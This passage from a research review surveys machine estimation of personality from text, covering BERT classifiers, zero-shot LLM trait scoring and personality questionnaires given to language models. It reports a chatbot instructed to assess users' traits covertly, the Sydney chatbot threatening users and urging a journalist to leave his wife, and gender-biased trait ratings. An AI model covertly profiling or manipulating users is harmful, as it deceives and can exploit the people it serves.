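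The four-point difference is poor evidence for either view. Gjurković and colleagues point out that none of the users in the comparison had both kinds of label, so the difference may come from the people rather than the labels. Users who state their type may also tweet about it. When Celli and Lepri used software to search for the best algorithm, accuracy improved by 15 per cent for emotional stability and 12 per cent for agreeableness, but by no more than 2 per cent for any MBTI dimension. The choice of algorithm could therefore affect accuracy more than the choice between types and traits. A better test would predict both types and traits from the same people's text, which is possible for 393 people in PANDORA.

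### From hand-made features to BERT

Some researchers looked for new data, while others replaced hand-made features with neural networks that learn their own. These networks represent each word as a list of numbers, called a vector. They learn the vectors from large amounts of text, so that words used in similar ways have similar vectors. "Anxious" and "worried" therefore start with similar vectors, and a program can apply what it learns about one to the other.

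In 2017 Navonil Majumder and colleagues applied a convolutional network to the Essays corpus. Such a network slides many filters along each sentence. Each filter computes a weighted sum of the vectors of a few neighbouring words, and the sum is large where the words match the pattern the filter has learned. Majumder and colleagues combined the results into a vector for each sentence and then for the whole essay, added Mairesse and colleagues' hand-made features, and passed everything to a small classifier. Average accuracy over the five traits was 58.0 per cent, about the same as Mairesse and colleagues had achieved ten years earlier.

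A filter sees only a few words at a time. BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018, relates every word to all the others in a passage. It learned to fill in words that its developers had hidden, using the text on both sides, and researchers use it to turn text into vectors instead of to write replies. Mehta, Fatehi and colleagues, in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down*, built a personality classifier on it in 2020. It works as follows:

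1. The software splits an essay into tokens and keeps at most 512 of them, because BERT can't take more. The researchers tried the first 512, the last 512 and a mixture of both ends.
2. BERT gives each token a starting vector of 768 numbers and passes the vectors through 12 layers. In each layer, it updates a token's vector with a weighted average of information from all the tokens, giving more weight to those that are relevant to it. "Sick" therefore ends up with a different vector in "sick of my job" than in "sick in bed".
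3. The software reduces the token vectors to one vector for the essay, for instance by averaging them.
4. A small network with 50 hidden units turns the essay's vector into a probability that the writer is high on the trait. It has about 38,500 adjustable weights, and the researchers trained it separately from BERT, whose own weights stayed fixed.

The team used ten-fold cross-validation and averaged the results over ten random starting points. Average accuracy was 60.6 per cent, compared with 58.3 per cent for the same small network with hand-made features and 51.4 per cent for always guessing the larger class. A larger version of BERT (59.7 per cent) and a combination of BERT with the hand-made features (59.1 per cent) both did slightly worse.

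Even the 2.3-point gain may be somewhat overstated, because Mehta and colleagues chose settings, such as which part of the essay to use, by testing them on the complete dataset. They warn that this can lead to overestimates.

### What fine-tuning changed

In *Pushing on Personality Detection from Verbal Behavior*, Kerz, Zanwar and colleagues (2022) combined BERT with a second network that tracks 437 hand-made features from sentence to sentence instead of averaging them over the text. They compared a version that kept BERT's weights fixed, as in Mehta and colleagues' model, with a fine-tuned version, in which training adjusted BERT's weights along with the rest.

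| Average accuracy | Fixed BERT | Fine-tuned BERT | Combination of ten fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays (Big Five) | 61.3% | 62.3% | 63.5% |
| Kaggle forum posts (MBTI) | 77.0% | 85.4% | 86.5% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by one percentage point on the essays and by more than eight on the forum posts. It raised accuracy on judging versus perceiving from 66 to 80 per cent, although Štajner and Yenikent's annotators had found few signs of either preference.

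Label leakage would explain the difference. The posts come from a forum about personality, and Kerz and colleagues describe no step that removes type names from them. With fixed weights, a type name is one word among up to 510, and averaging dilutes it, but a fine-tuned model can learn to pick it out. The students who wrote the essays had no reason to mention their test results, so the essays contained no such clue for a fine-tuned model to use.

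The size of the result also points to leakage. The forum members are almost evenly divided between thinking and feeling, and the combined model classified 85.7 per cent of them correctly. If MBTI scores have a retest correlation of .84, as the test's publishers found, observed scores correlate √.84 = .92 with true ones. By the formula for converting correlations to accuracy, someone who knew everyone's true score would match only 87 per cent of the labels. Without leakage, the model would have nearly reached this limit from a few pages of each person's posts. Forum members who have taken the test several times may have more stable types than the average person, which would raise the limit, but leakage is the simpler explanation.

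### Nineteen years of results on the Essays corpus

*HyperPersona* (Heydari and Ramezani, 2026), a later study of the essays, represents each essay as a network with one node for the document, one for each sentence and one for each word. Each node has a vector from BERT, and the model passes information between linked nodes. Average accuracy was 63.4 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent when the model used sentences alone.

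| Year | Method | Average accuracy | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Hand-made features (Mairesse and colleagues) | 58% | .24 |
| 2017 | Convolutional network (Majumder and colleagues) | 58.0% | .25 |
| 2019 | RoBERTa (Jiang and colleagues) | 61.2% | .34 |
| 2020 | BERT with a small network (Mehta and colleagues) | 60.6% | .33 |
| 2022 | Fine-tuned BERT with sentence features (Kerz and colleagues) | 63.5% | .41 |
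| 2026 | Network of document, sentences and words (Heydari and Ramezani) | 63.4% | .41 |

Accuracy has risen by less than six points in nineteen years, and not at all since 2022. Heydari and Ramezani say their model outperforms the state of the art, but their table of earlier results omits Kerz and colleagues' 63.5 per cent. They also tested it on only one fifth of the essays, about 490, which gives a margin of error of about four points for each trait, larger than several of the differences between recent models.

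Still, the improvement since 2007 is probably real. A correlation of .41 from one essay is slightly higher than the .38 that Park and colleagues reached with Facebook posts, even though their users had written several times as much.

### Reports of 80 per cent

A few publications report about 80 per cent on the same essays. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual range at 55 to 65 per cent and traces one of the higher figures, which a later study used as its benchmark, to a 2022 paper by Zhu and colleagues. By the conversion formula, 80 per cent accuracy implies a correlation of .81 with the students' questionnaire scores. In the Norwegian study of the Big Five Inventory-2, extraversion scores on the new and old questionnaires correlated .83. To reach 80 per cent, twenty minutes of free writing would have to predict a student's questionnaire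 score nearly as well as a second questionnaire does.

Di Cursi and colleagues object that Zhu and colleagues gave no separate results for high and low scorers, so the overall figure might hide poor performance on one group. The problem is serious when the groups differ in size. In Di Cursi and colleagues' version of PANDORA, 82 per cent of the texts are labelled "not conscientious", so a program could reach 82 per cent accuracy by giving every text that label. They recommend reporting recall for each class, which would expose such a program because its recall for conscientious writers would be zero.

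On the essays, however, the two groups are almost equal in size, so accuracy is the average of their recalls. If accuracy is 80 per cent, neither group's recall can be below 60 per cent, because the other's can't exceed 100. The F-measure for the worse group would be at least .75. Separate results for each group would be useful, but even if they were as uneven as possible, 80 per cent accuracy would be far better than anything in the table above.

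A more likely explanation is that the training and test data were not kept fully separate. Researchers may select features using all the essays, stop training when accuracy on the test essays peaks, or create altered copies of essays before dividing the data, so that near-duplicates end up on both sides. Oberlander and Nowson's 93 per cent on weblogs is an example of how large the effect can be. Readers cannot detect such a mistake from the accuracy figure alone. Someone would have to repeat the experiment with test essays that played no part in any earlier choice.

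### Why accuracy stays low

Errors in the questionnaire scores put some students in the wrong half, so even a perfect program would seem to make mistakes. But these errors lower the measured accuracy only slightly. If the questionnaire's reliability is .85, a correlation of .41 with its scores implies one of .41/√.85 = .44 with the true traits, and accuracy measured against the true traits would be 65 per cent instead of 63.5.

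Wrong labels also make the program's training worse. Fang and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Nazar Akrami and colleagues in which models did better with a small dataset of accurate scores than with a large one of inaccurate scores. The calculation above doesn't include this effect, so better questionnaires might help by more than 1.5 points.

Another possible reason is that much of an essay has nothing to do with the traits. In *BIG5-TPoT*, Le, Chandra and colleagues (2025) tried to select the relevant parts. They used 5,810 newer essays that students wrote between 2015 and 2023, along with the students' scores on a 60-item questionnaire. Half have more than 890 tokens, so a model that reads only the first 512 misses over 40 per cent of a typical essay.

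Their method first turns every sentence of the essay into a vector, and does the same for the questionnaire items on the trait and for reversed versions of those items. It then computes how similar each sentence is to the closest item, on a scale from 0 to 1, and drops sentences below .2. The essay's vector is a weighted average of the rest:

weight of a sentence = its similarity / sum of the similarities of all the sentences kept

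So a sentence about feeling sorry for a roommate counts more in predicting agreeableness than one about the weather. A small network predicts the trait score from the average.

| | Average error: same score for everyone | Average error: first 512 tokens | Average error: selected sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .520 | .515 | .503 |
| Conscientiousness | .550 | .548 | .538 |
| Extraversion | .587 | .578 | .564 |
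| Agreeableness | .490 | .492 | .480 |
| Neuroticism | .652 | .628 | .608 |

Selecting sentences helped on every trait, but the errors remained close to those from giving everyone the average score. They were 7 per cent lower for neuroticism and 2 per cent lower for agreeableness, which correspond to correlations of about .36 and .20. Le and colleagues also report "accuracy" of 48 to 59 per cent, counting a prediction as correct if it is within half a point of the true score on a five-point scale. Giving everyone the average score is right 45 to 57 per cent of the time on the same measure. These figures can't be compared with the share of people placed in the correct half.

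Le and colleagues suggest that the essays may be too short to serve as a benchmark. Three quarters of them have 55 sentences or fewer, and may not mention much of what the 60 questions cover.

Other kinds of data give similar results. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality via Facebook Data Mining*, a meta-analysis, found an average correlation of .33 between predictions from Facebook data and users' personality scores. Hinds and Joinson, in *Digital data and personality*, pooled studies of computers and of human judges. The average correlation with self-reports was .30 for computers and .38 for human judges, equivalent to placing about 60 and 62 per cent of people in the correct half.

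Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell instead found that a computer was more accurate than human judges, but it had a large set of likes and a 100-item questionnaire to learn from, and few other studies have had both. The pooled figures come from different people and materials, so they don't establish that human judges are better. But they suggest that the plateau isn't limited to the essays or to one kind of program, because human judges also recover only a modest part of what people report about themselves.

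## 2023 to 2026: language models estimate people's traits without training

Every classifier in the previous sections learned from texts by people with known trait scores. A large language model can estimate traits without such examples. In zero-shot estimation, a researcher gives the model a text and asks in ordinary words for the writer's traits. This can work because pretraining data includes a lot of writing about personality, so a model can associate mentions of parties with extraversion without training on Facebook users' trait scores. Researchers still need questionnaire scores to check the estimates, but they don't need thousands of them for training.

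### From a text to a trait score

A simple prompt might read:

> Read the posts below. Rate the person who wrote them on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Reply with five numbers only.

The prompt ends with the posts, and the model replies with scores such as "4, 3, 2, 4, 3", which a short program extracts. Researchers often repeat the request and average the scores.

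Some researchers ask the model only whether the writer is high or low on each trait. Others ask for a score, though not always from 1 to 5. Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, used a scale from −0.5 to +0.5. Researchers can also ask the model to predict the writer's answer to each item of a questionnaire, then score those answers in the usual way.

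Longer prompts add trait definitions, lists of adjectives or questionnaire items. With a chain-of-thought prompt, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A one-shot prompt includes one labelled example, so it is not strictly zero-shot.

How closely the estimates appear to match self-reports depends on the measure researchers use. If a model rates everyone exactly one point too low, its scores correlate perfectly with the self-reports but have an average error of one point.

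### First tests with GPT-3 and ChatGPT

In 2023 Adithya Ganesan and colleagues tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on myPersonality users with at least 20 posts. Di Cursi and colleagues report that the prompts described the traits with textbook definitions, word lists or questionnaire items. GPT-3's F-measure ranged from about .3 to .56. It did worse than Park and colleagues' regression model, which was trained on Facebook posts, except with some of the prompts that contained questionnaire items. Its results got worse when Ganesan and colleagues asked for three levels of a trait instead of two.

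Ji, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Good Personality Recognizer?*, tested gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, on the Essays corpus and on the English tweets from the 2015 PAN task. They asked it to rate each writer "low" or "high" on all five traits at once. On the essays, it was right 57.4 per cent of the time with a plain prompt, 57.8 per cent with a chain-of-thought prompt and 58.2 per cent with a one-shot prompt. RoBERTa, which they had fine-tuned on the training essays, reached 57.3 per cent. Without training on the task, ChatGPT did about as well as Mairesse and colleagues' trained programs had in 2007.

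Ji and colleagues also tried telling the model to analyse the text at the level of words, sentences or the whole document. The document-level prompt scored 58.3 per cent, which they concluded narrowed the gap to the best existing system. But the test set held only about 247 essays, so the margin of error was six points for each trait and the differences between prompts could easily be chance. On the tweets, the chain-of-thought prompt scored 60.7 per cent and the plain one 57.3, but that test set covered only about 30 people. The "best existing system" was the one with the doubtful 80 per cent on the essays, so the gap to trained models was probably about five points rather than more than twenty.

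### Facebook posts

*Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users* (Peters and Matz, 2024) used the latest 200 status updates of each of 1,000 myPersonality users, about 3,400 words per person. Peters and Matz sent the updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in batches of 20, asked for scores from 1 to 5, made each request three times and averaged the results. Correlations were close to their highest level well before the models had scored all 200 updates.

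In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025) repeated the idea with newer models and posts. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro two years of Facebook activity by 1,214 Italians, most women and most under 26. Their prompt defined each trait, and they ran it ten times for each person and year. The table compares both studies with Park and colleagues' trained model.

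| Trait | Trained model (Park and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 (Peters and Matz) | GPT-4 (Peters and Matz) | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro combined (Marengo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .43 | .28 | .33 | .31 |
| Conscientiousness | .37 | .22 | .26 | .23 |
| Extraversion | .42 | .29 | .32 | .27 |
| Agreeableness | .35 | .30 | .32 | .24 |
| Neuroticism | .35 | .26 | .29 | .18 |

The average correlation for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together was .29. Peters and Matz describe this as similar to the accuracy of trained models, but their 2023 preprint, *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, called it slightly lower, which fits the evidence better. All their users had answered 100 questionnaire items, and for users like these the predictions of Park and colleagues' trained model correlated .41 with self-reports. GPT-4's average of .31 is equivalent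 to placing 60 per cent of people in the correct half of the distribution, compared with 63 per cent for the trained model.

The Italian study's questionnaire had only two items per trait, with alphas from .32 for agreeableness to .70 for extraversion, so its lower correlations don't show that the newer models were worse. Correcting for this unreliability with the attenuation formula raises the correlation from .24 to .42 for agreeableness and from .31 to .48 for openness. The corrected figures are probably too high, because alpha tends to understate the reliability of such short scales.

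The estimates were much more reliable than valid. Averages of ten runs had reliabilities of at least .95. When Marengo and colleagues averaged over both years, the two models' scores correlated .58 to .83 with each other, but even the combined scores correlated no more than .31 with people's self-reports. The models were given the same posts and had probably learned similar associations in pretraining, so they could agree on a wrong score.

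### Chatbots that ask questions

Much of what Facebook users write has little to do with their personality, but a chatbot can ask about what is missing. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, had 566 Americans each exchange 15 messages with a chatbot based on GPT-4. The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions. After the chat, the participants filled in a 60-item questionnaire, and GPT-4 estimated their traits from the transcript.

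| Instruction to the chatbot | Average correlation | Range across traits and groups | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out the user's Big Five traits without revealing it | .44 | .25 to .64 | 65% |
| Get to know the user | .22 | .07 to .37 | 57% |
| Be a helpful assistant | .12 | .00 to .21 | 54% |

The researchers also told half the participants to have a natural conversation and the other half to use the chatbot however they wanted. The difference in instructions had no significant effect.

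The chatbot's questions probably explain most of the gap. People asked how they like to spend a free evening will often describe themselves much as they would on a questionnaire, so an estimate from such a conversation is partly based on self-report. Requests for help with a recipe or a spreadsheet contain much less self-description. Several correlations in the assistant condition were still significantly above zero, so ordinary use of a chatbot reveals something about personality, but too little to judge an individual.

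Participants knew they were talking to an AI but not that it was assessing them. They found the covert assessment about as natural and pleasant as the conversation in which the chatbot only tried to get to know them. A company could therefore estimate its users' traits this way without them noticing.

*Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Chawota, 2026) supports the explanation that the questions matter. Writing tasks designed to bring out a particular trait gave more valid scores than generic ones, because people's answers contained more information about the trait. When the models were trained to predict direct evaluations of the answers, their predictions correlated with those evaluations at .83 on average. Evaluations of a text are much easier to predict than its author's self-report, as Mairesse and colleagues also found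 with listeners' ratings of recordings.

### Interviews, streams of thought and video diaries

Real interviews gave much weaker results. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) used interviews in which American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The participants came from studies of how people adjust to events such as illness or stress at work, and 518 had usable scores on the ten-item BFI-10. The researchers tested GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.3 70B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, item by item and trait by trait.

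The highest correlation was .27, for GPT-4.1 mini on the item about being lazy. For whole traits the highest was .25, for conscientiousness, and no model exceeded .15 on any other trait. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was below .10 in nearly all cases. Chain-of-thought prompts didn't help. DeepSeek had some of the smallest errors and the lowest correlations, as one would expect from a model that gives most people similar scores. Repeated runs with GPT-4o mini agreed closely, with reliabilities of .81 to 1.00 for the five traits, so random variation in the answers doesn't explain the weak results.

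The short questionnaire explains only part of this. If the 60-item questionnaire in the chatbot study had a reliability of .85, the correlation of .44 implies a true correlation of .48. A questionnaire with a reliability of .50 would reduce that only to .34. The topic of the interviews may have mattered more. Someone who has just fallen ill may sound anxious whatever their usual level of neuroticism, so the transcript shows a state more clearly than a trait. The researchers had also removed punctuation and filler phrases, which may carry some information. These explanations do not account for the results on the item "is outgoing, sociable", where all three models' scores correlated negatively with participants' answers, although extraversion is usually among the easier traits to predict. When the group later added GPT-5 mini, none of its ten item scores correlated more than .14 with participants'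 answers.

Other interviews have given better results. In *Can large language models assess personality from asynchronous video interviews?*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated 685 people from simulated video interviews. Their ratings were about as valid as those of a model built for the task, or more so.

The most favourable recent evidence comes from *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026). Seven commercial models, including versions of ChatGPT and Claude, scored transcripts of people saying whatever came to mind and of short daily video diaries. The University of Michigan's announcement, *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, reports that the samples included more than 160 people in total and that the models answered personality questions as each person would.

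The language model's scores agreed with self-reports at least as closely as other people's ratings, repeated short surveys in daily life and purpose-built machine learning models do. The scores also predicted daily behaviour, emotions and stress, and whether people had received a mental health diagnosis or sought treatment. These outcomes are useful evidence because they test the scores against something other than a personality questionnaire. But a diary may mention a stressful week or a therapist directly, and the model could then predict stress or treatment without any insight into personality.

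Results differed between models, and the average of all the models' estimates agreed best with self-reports. Averaging models works like averaging single acts, but the gain is small because the models share many of their errors. By the same formula, if seven models each correlated .30 with self-reports and .70 with one another, their average would correlate .35 with self-reports, and adding more such models could never raise this above .30/√.70 = .36.

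Wright and colleagues' diaries covered several days, so they averaged over more occasions than a single interview does. This may explain part of the difference from Zhu and colleagues' results, but the models, questionnaires and people also differed. A direct test would need to run the same models on both kinds of text.

### Yes-or-no questions and refusals

In a harder test of zero-shot estimation, Di Cursi and colleagues gave five models one text at a time and asked whether a trait was present (1) or absent (0). The models were GPT-4 and four small ones with downloadable weights (Phi-3, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B). The texts were the student essays, the posts of 250 myPersonality users, and 14,221 texts from PANDORA with a median length of 25 words. A simple prompt only named the trait, and an enriched prompt, which they used with the small models, added a description, typical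 behaviours and adjectives.

This made 135 combinations of model, prompt, dataset and trait. The F-measure was at least .5 for both "present" and "absent" in only 13 of them. Tossing a coin for each text would give about .5 for both when the two labels are equally common. Mistral had the best result, about .6 for each label, on agreeableness in the Facebook posts. No model consistently beat the older trained systems.

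Much of the problem was the models' cut-off between "high" and "low". Suppose a model's estimates of a trait correlate .30 with people's true scores. If it labels the upper half "high", it will be right 60 per cent of the time. If it labels 90 per cent of people "high", it will be right only 54 per cent of the time, and its F-measure for low scorers will be about .24, even though the underlying estimates are the same. The enriched prompts mostly shifted the cut-off, so the models answered "present" more often, which improved recall for people with the trait and worsened it for people without it. Researchers can choose the cut-off themselves if they ask the model for a score instead of a yes-or-no answer.

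Phi-3 gave invalid replies for more than 80 per cent of the essays with the simple prompt, some of them refusals and some rambling, but none with the enriched prompt. GPT-4 gave no valid answer for about 1 per cent of the essays and 5 per cent of the PANDORA texts. Di Cursi and colleagues attribute these failures to its safety filters. They worded the prompts for the small models as questions about the text, not the person, because many models decline to assess people psychologically.

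How researchers treat refusals affects the results. Di Cursi and colleagues excluded invalid replies. If models refuse mainly when a text contains little information, this makes accuracy look higher than it would be in use. Ji and colleagues instead replaced ChatGPT's refusals with the more common label in the training data. This keeps every person in the test but counts guesses the model didn't make. One refusal they quote was for lack of information in the text, which was quite possibly the best answer available.

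### Do models flatter people?

Several studies found that models rated people's traits too favourably. GPT-3 tended to predict high openness and low neuroticism. In 2024 Erik Derner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the traits of 155 Czech participants as low, medium or high from four short letters each, and it often chose "high" and rarely "low". When models scored whole traits from Zhu and colleagues' interviews, they put far too many people in the top group for agreeableness and conscientiousness.

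On Facebook posts, the bias was in the opposite direction. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro all underestimated agreeableness and conscientiousness compared with self-reports, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also overestimated neuroticism. Even in Zhu and colleagues' study, the models gave too few high scores on many items when they answered the questionnaire item by item.

Language models therefore have no general tendency to rate people's traits too favourably. The kind of text probably matters. Derner and colleagues' participants wrote a job application, a letter from a holiday, a complaint and an apology, and most people try to make a good impression in at least two of those. Facebook users swear and complain more freely. People may also rate themselves too favourably, in which case a model that rates them as less agreeable could be more accurate.

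A bias that shifts everyone's score equally does not affect correlations, but one that differs between groups can be unfair. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated women as more open, conscientious and extraverted than men, although women's and men's self-reports didn't differ significantly on these traits. The models also exaggerated the difference in agreeableness and missed women's higher self-reported neuroticism. They ranked women relative to other women about as well as they ranked men relative to other men. However, an employer who used the models' conscientiousness scores to compare men with women would still favour women because of a difference that the self-reports don't support.

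### Comparison with friends, partners and strangers

Peters and Matz had ratings from Facebook friends for 68 of their users. These ratings correlated .30 on average with self-reports, about the same as GPT-4's scores did in the full sample. Peters and Matz concluded that ChatGPT was on a par with human observers. But with 68 people, the friends' correlation has a margin of error of about .2 either way, so the models could be clearly better or worse than friends.

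GPT-4's scores and the friends' ratings correlated .28. If they were related only through what each shares with the self-reports, the expected correlation would be about .30 × .31 = .09. The difference suggests that the model's scores partly reflect how people come across to others, although .09 is within the margin of error.

In a more direct comparison by Derner and colleagues, the participants' partners described them on the same 44-item questionnaire, and two strangers rated them from the letters. According to Di Cursi and colleagues, both the partners and the strangers consistently did better than GPT-4. The strangers are the fairer comparison because, like GPT-4, they had only the letters to go on.

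According to the University of Michigan's announcement, Wright and colleagues did not test the models against ratings by participants' friends and family. Their results are sometimes described as showing that AI knows people better than their friends and family do, and the announcement also makes that comparison, but the benchmark comes from earlier research on other people.

### Which words carry the signal

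A correlation does not show what in a text led to the estimate. A model might respond to the writer's style, the topic, or stereotypes linked to clues about age and gender. In *LEX-EC*, Harbison and Goel (2026) tested this by hiding part of the text. They kept function words, words for emotions and ways of thinking, punctuation and emoticons, and replaced everything else with underscores. "I was so happy at the football game in Texas" might become "I was so happy at the _ in _". If the correlation persists, the remaining text is enough to produce it, whereas a drop means that the hidden words contributed.

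They applied this to student essays of about 670 words, introductions of about 90 words that 226 graduate students posted in a course forum, and single Facebook updates of about 17 words from 164 people. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, which OpenAI released in March 2026. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4 mini on all 2,468 essays, with answers of "high" or "low".

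| Trait | Correlation, full essay | Correlation, masked essay |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | .17 | .16 |
| Conscientiousness | .22 | .12 |
| Extraversion | .19 | .15 |
| Agreeableness | .15 | .15 |
| Neuroticism | .12 | .08 |

Hiding certain words, including those for work, school and plans, removed nearly half of the correlation for conscientiousness. The remaining words were enough to estimate agreeableness and openness. This doesn't prove that the model relied on those remaining words in the full essays, because style and topic can carry the same information.

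In the forum introductions, the models predicted only extraversion with any regularity. The correlation was significant in seven of ten combinations of model and prompt before masking, and in two afterwards. The course had asked students about their hobbies and backgrounds, so the models probably relied on what students said they liked doing. Single Facebook updates contained almost no usable information. Only 4 of 50 correlations were significant, when chance alone would produce two or three.

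Asking a model for its reasons doesn't replace such a test. Half of GPT-4o mini's explanations for its extraversion ratings referred only to language or emotion. With a prompt to rely on linguistic evidence, this rose to 68 per cent, but predictions did not consistently improve. With the basic prompt, explanations for wrong "high" ratings mentioned sport and fitness as often as explanations for correct ones.

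GPT-5.4 mini was about as accurate on the full essays as gpt-3.5-turbo was with the plain prompt in 2023, at around 57 per cent. The GPT-5.4 mini figure is converted from its average kappa of .14, using the fact that the essays are almost evenly split between high and low scorers. Current models can do better, because GPT-5.4 mini is a small model, and Harbison and Goel ran it once and asked only for high or low. Wright and colleagues got their best results by averaging several models' answers. Still, the five models in the audit performed similarly despite their different ages and developers, which suggests that the text limits accuracy at least as much as the model does.

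Training still improves estimates of personality traits. Harbison and Goel cite *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction*, in which small classifiers trained on language models' numerical representations of text outperformed zero-shot prompting on PANDORA. According to Di Cursi and colleagues, a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters did better on Chinese counselling dialogues than a Qwen model with 110 billion that had not been fine-tuned.

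### Essays that a model has rewritten

Many people now have a language model polish what they write, which could remove the traces of personality that all these methods need. Researchers can test this by having a model rewrite texts by people with known traits and comparing predictions before and after. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) uses 2,348 of the student essays for its prediction task and divides the students into high and low scorers at the median.

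In an earlier study from 2024, Zhivar Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Gemini rewrite texts, then predicted the writers' personality and other characteristics from the rewritten versions. Rewriting made the predictions slightly less accurate, but the losses were seldom statistically significant. Some well-known word markers, though, no longer indicated the writers' characteristics.

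Harbison and Goel's masking test suggests why some information about personality survives a rewrite. A rewritten essay usually keeps its topics, which seem to hold much of the information about conscientiousness. Agreeableness may be harder to predict after a rewrite, because the function words and emotional words that were enough to predict it are among the first things to change. The best trained models place only about 63 per cent of students in the correct half, so a rewrite that removed every trace of personality would lower accuracy by about 13 points, to chance.

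## 2022 to 2024: personality questionnaires given to language models

Researchers have used language models to judge people's traits. From 2022 they also gave the models personality questionnaires and scored the answers as they would a person's self-report.

Researchers gave personality questionnaires to language models for several reasons. *AI Psychometrics* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2024) assumes that models acquire traits, "metaphorically speaking", from the many people who wrote their training text, and that these traits may affect the models' output when companies use them to screen job applications or moderate posts. Established questionnaires were also more systematic than the questions earlier researchers had made up, such as asking a model whether it should kill people. Some social scientists hoped to use models in place of human participants and wanted to know what kind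 of participant they would get. Safety became another reason in 2023, when Microsoft's chatbot Sydney threatened users and encouraged a journalist to leave his wife, as St John's College, Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* recounts.

### How to test a model

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. The researcher puts an item in a prompt, with instructions and an answer scale.
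2. The model's answer comes either from text it generates or from the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.
3. The researcher reverses the answers to reverse-keyed items.
4. The average over a trait's items is the model's score.
5. The researcher repeats the test, often with different wording or settings.

Each step involves choices that can change the score. Suppose a model given the item "I am reserved" assigns probabilities of .05, .60, .30, .04 and .01 to the answers 1 to 5. A researcher who records the most probable answer gets 2, which becomes an extraversion score of 4 after reversal. One who samples many answers at a temperature of 1 and averages them gets 2.36, or 3.64 after reversal. Temperature also changes the average, because the software raises each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the average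 answer is 2.20, or 3.80 after reversal.

The researcher must also decide whether to ask each item in a fresh prompt or keep earlier items and answers in the prompt. Keeping them is closer to a normal test, because people remember what they have just answered, but it lets an early answer influence all the later ones.

### Statements for a model to continue

Early language models often continued a question instead of answering it. In *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models*, Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula (2022) therefore had each model continue 50 questionnaire statements, 30 times each. Given "I am full of ideas", for example, GPT-2 wrote that it was also a very creative person. According to *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?* (2024), the models were GPT-2, GPT-3, Transformer-XL and XLNet. A later revision added GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA.

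A second program then judged whether "This response is characterized by extraversion" described each continuation better than the same sentence with "introversion". The researchers converted the program's probabilities to a scale from 1 to 5. Median agreeableness ranged from 3.41 for GPT-2 to 4.41 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3 scored lowest on emotional stability, at 2.79.

Karra and colleagues' method is closer to an observer rating than to the self-report they say it builds on, because another program judges how the text comes across. The opening statements also influence the result. After "I don't talk a lot", GPT-2 wrote that it was "more of an introvert", and almost any sensible continuation would say something similar. The quoted statements match a public questionnaire in which eight of the ten emotional stability items describe someone who is anxious, moody or irritable. A model that just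 stays consistent with these statements would score low on emotional stability, which may explain GPT-3's result.

Karra and colleagues' own comparison supports this concern. They measured the distance between the trait scores of GPT-2's text and those of text like its training data, where zero means the two sets of scores have the same distribution. For extraversion, the distance was .05 when GPT-2 wrote without a prompt and .63 when it continued questionnaire statements. They concluded that the statements bring out traits that don't show in mostly factual text, but an equally good explanation is that the statements introduced those traits.

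### GPT-3 as a participant

In *Who is GPT-3?*, Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022) asked GPT-3 for numerical answers to two questionnaires: the 60-item HEXACO, which adds honesty-humility to traits similar to the Big Five, and a 21-item questionnaire on ten values. They presented each item separately at 11 temperatures from 0 to 1 and collected 100 answers per item at every temperature except 0.

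GPT-3's average trait scores were between 3.05 and 3.75, mostly close to human averages. When prompted for its age and gender, it gave an average age of 27.5 and answered "female" about two thirds of the time. But it scored relatively low on emotionality, on which women usually score higher than men. Temperature had a small effect on trait scores. Agreeableness, for instance, rose from 3.10 at temperature 0 to 3.28 at temperature 1.

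The values questionnaire showed how much the procedure can matter. Each item describes someone with a particular goal, and the respondent rates how similar they are to that person. After the scores are reversed, a 6 means the value is very important to the respondent.

| Value | Items asked separately | Earlier answers in the prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 5.87 | 2.69 | 3.54 |
| Power | 5.34 | 2.92 | 4.03 |
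| Conformity | 4.51 | 2.17 | 4.19 |
| Benevolence | 5.95 | 5.30 | 4.96 |
| Self-direction | 5.84 | 5.42 | 4.79 |

When GPT-3 was not shown its earlier answers, it rated nearly every value as important. This may be acquiescence, which the questionnaire cannot be used to detect because it has no reverse-keyed items. It could also be a preference for the number 1, which stood for "very much like me". When GPT-3 was shown its earlier answers, its scores varied more and fitted the theory behind the questionnaire better. Security went from the third most important value to the second least important. Miotto and colleagues regard the version with memory as more like human test-taking, but it is hard to say which version, if either, describes GPT-3's values.

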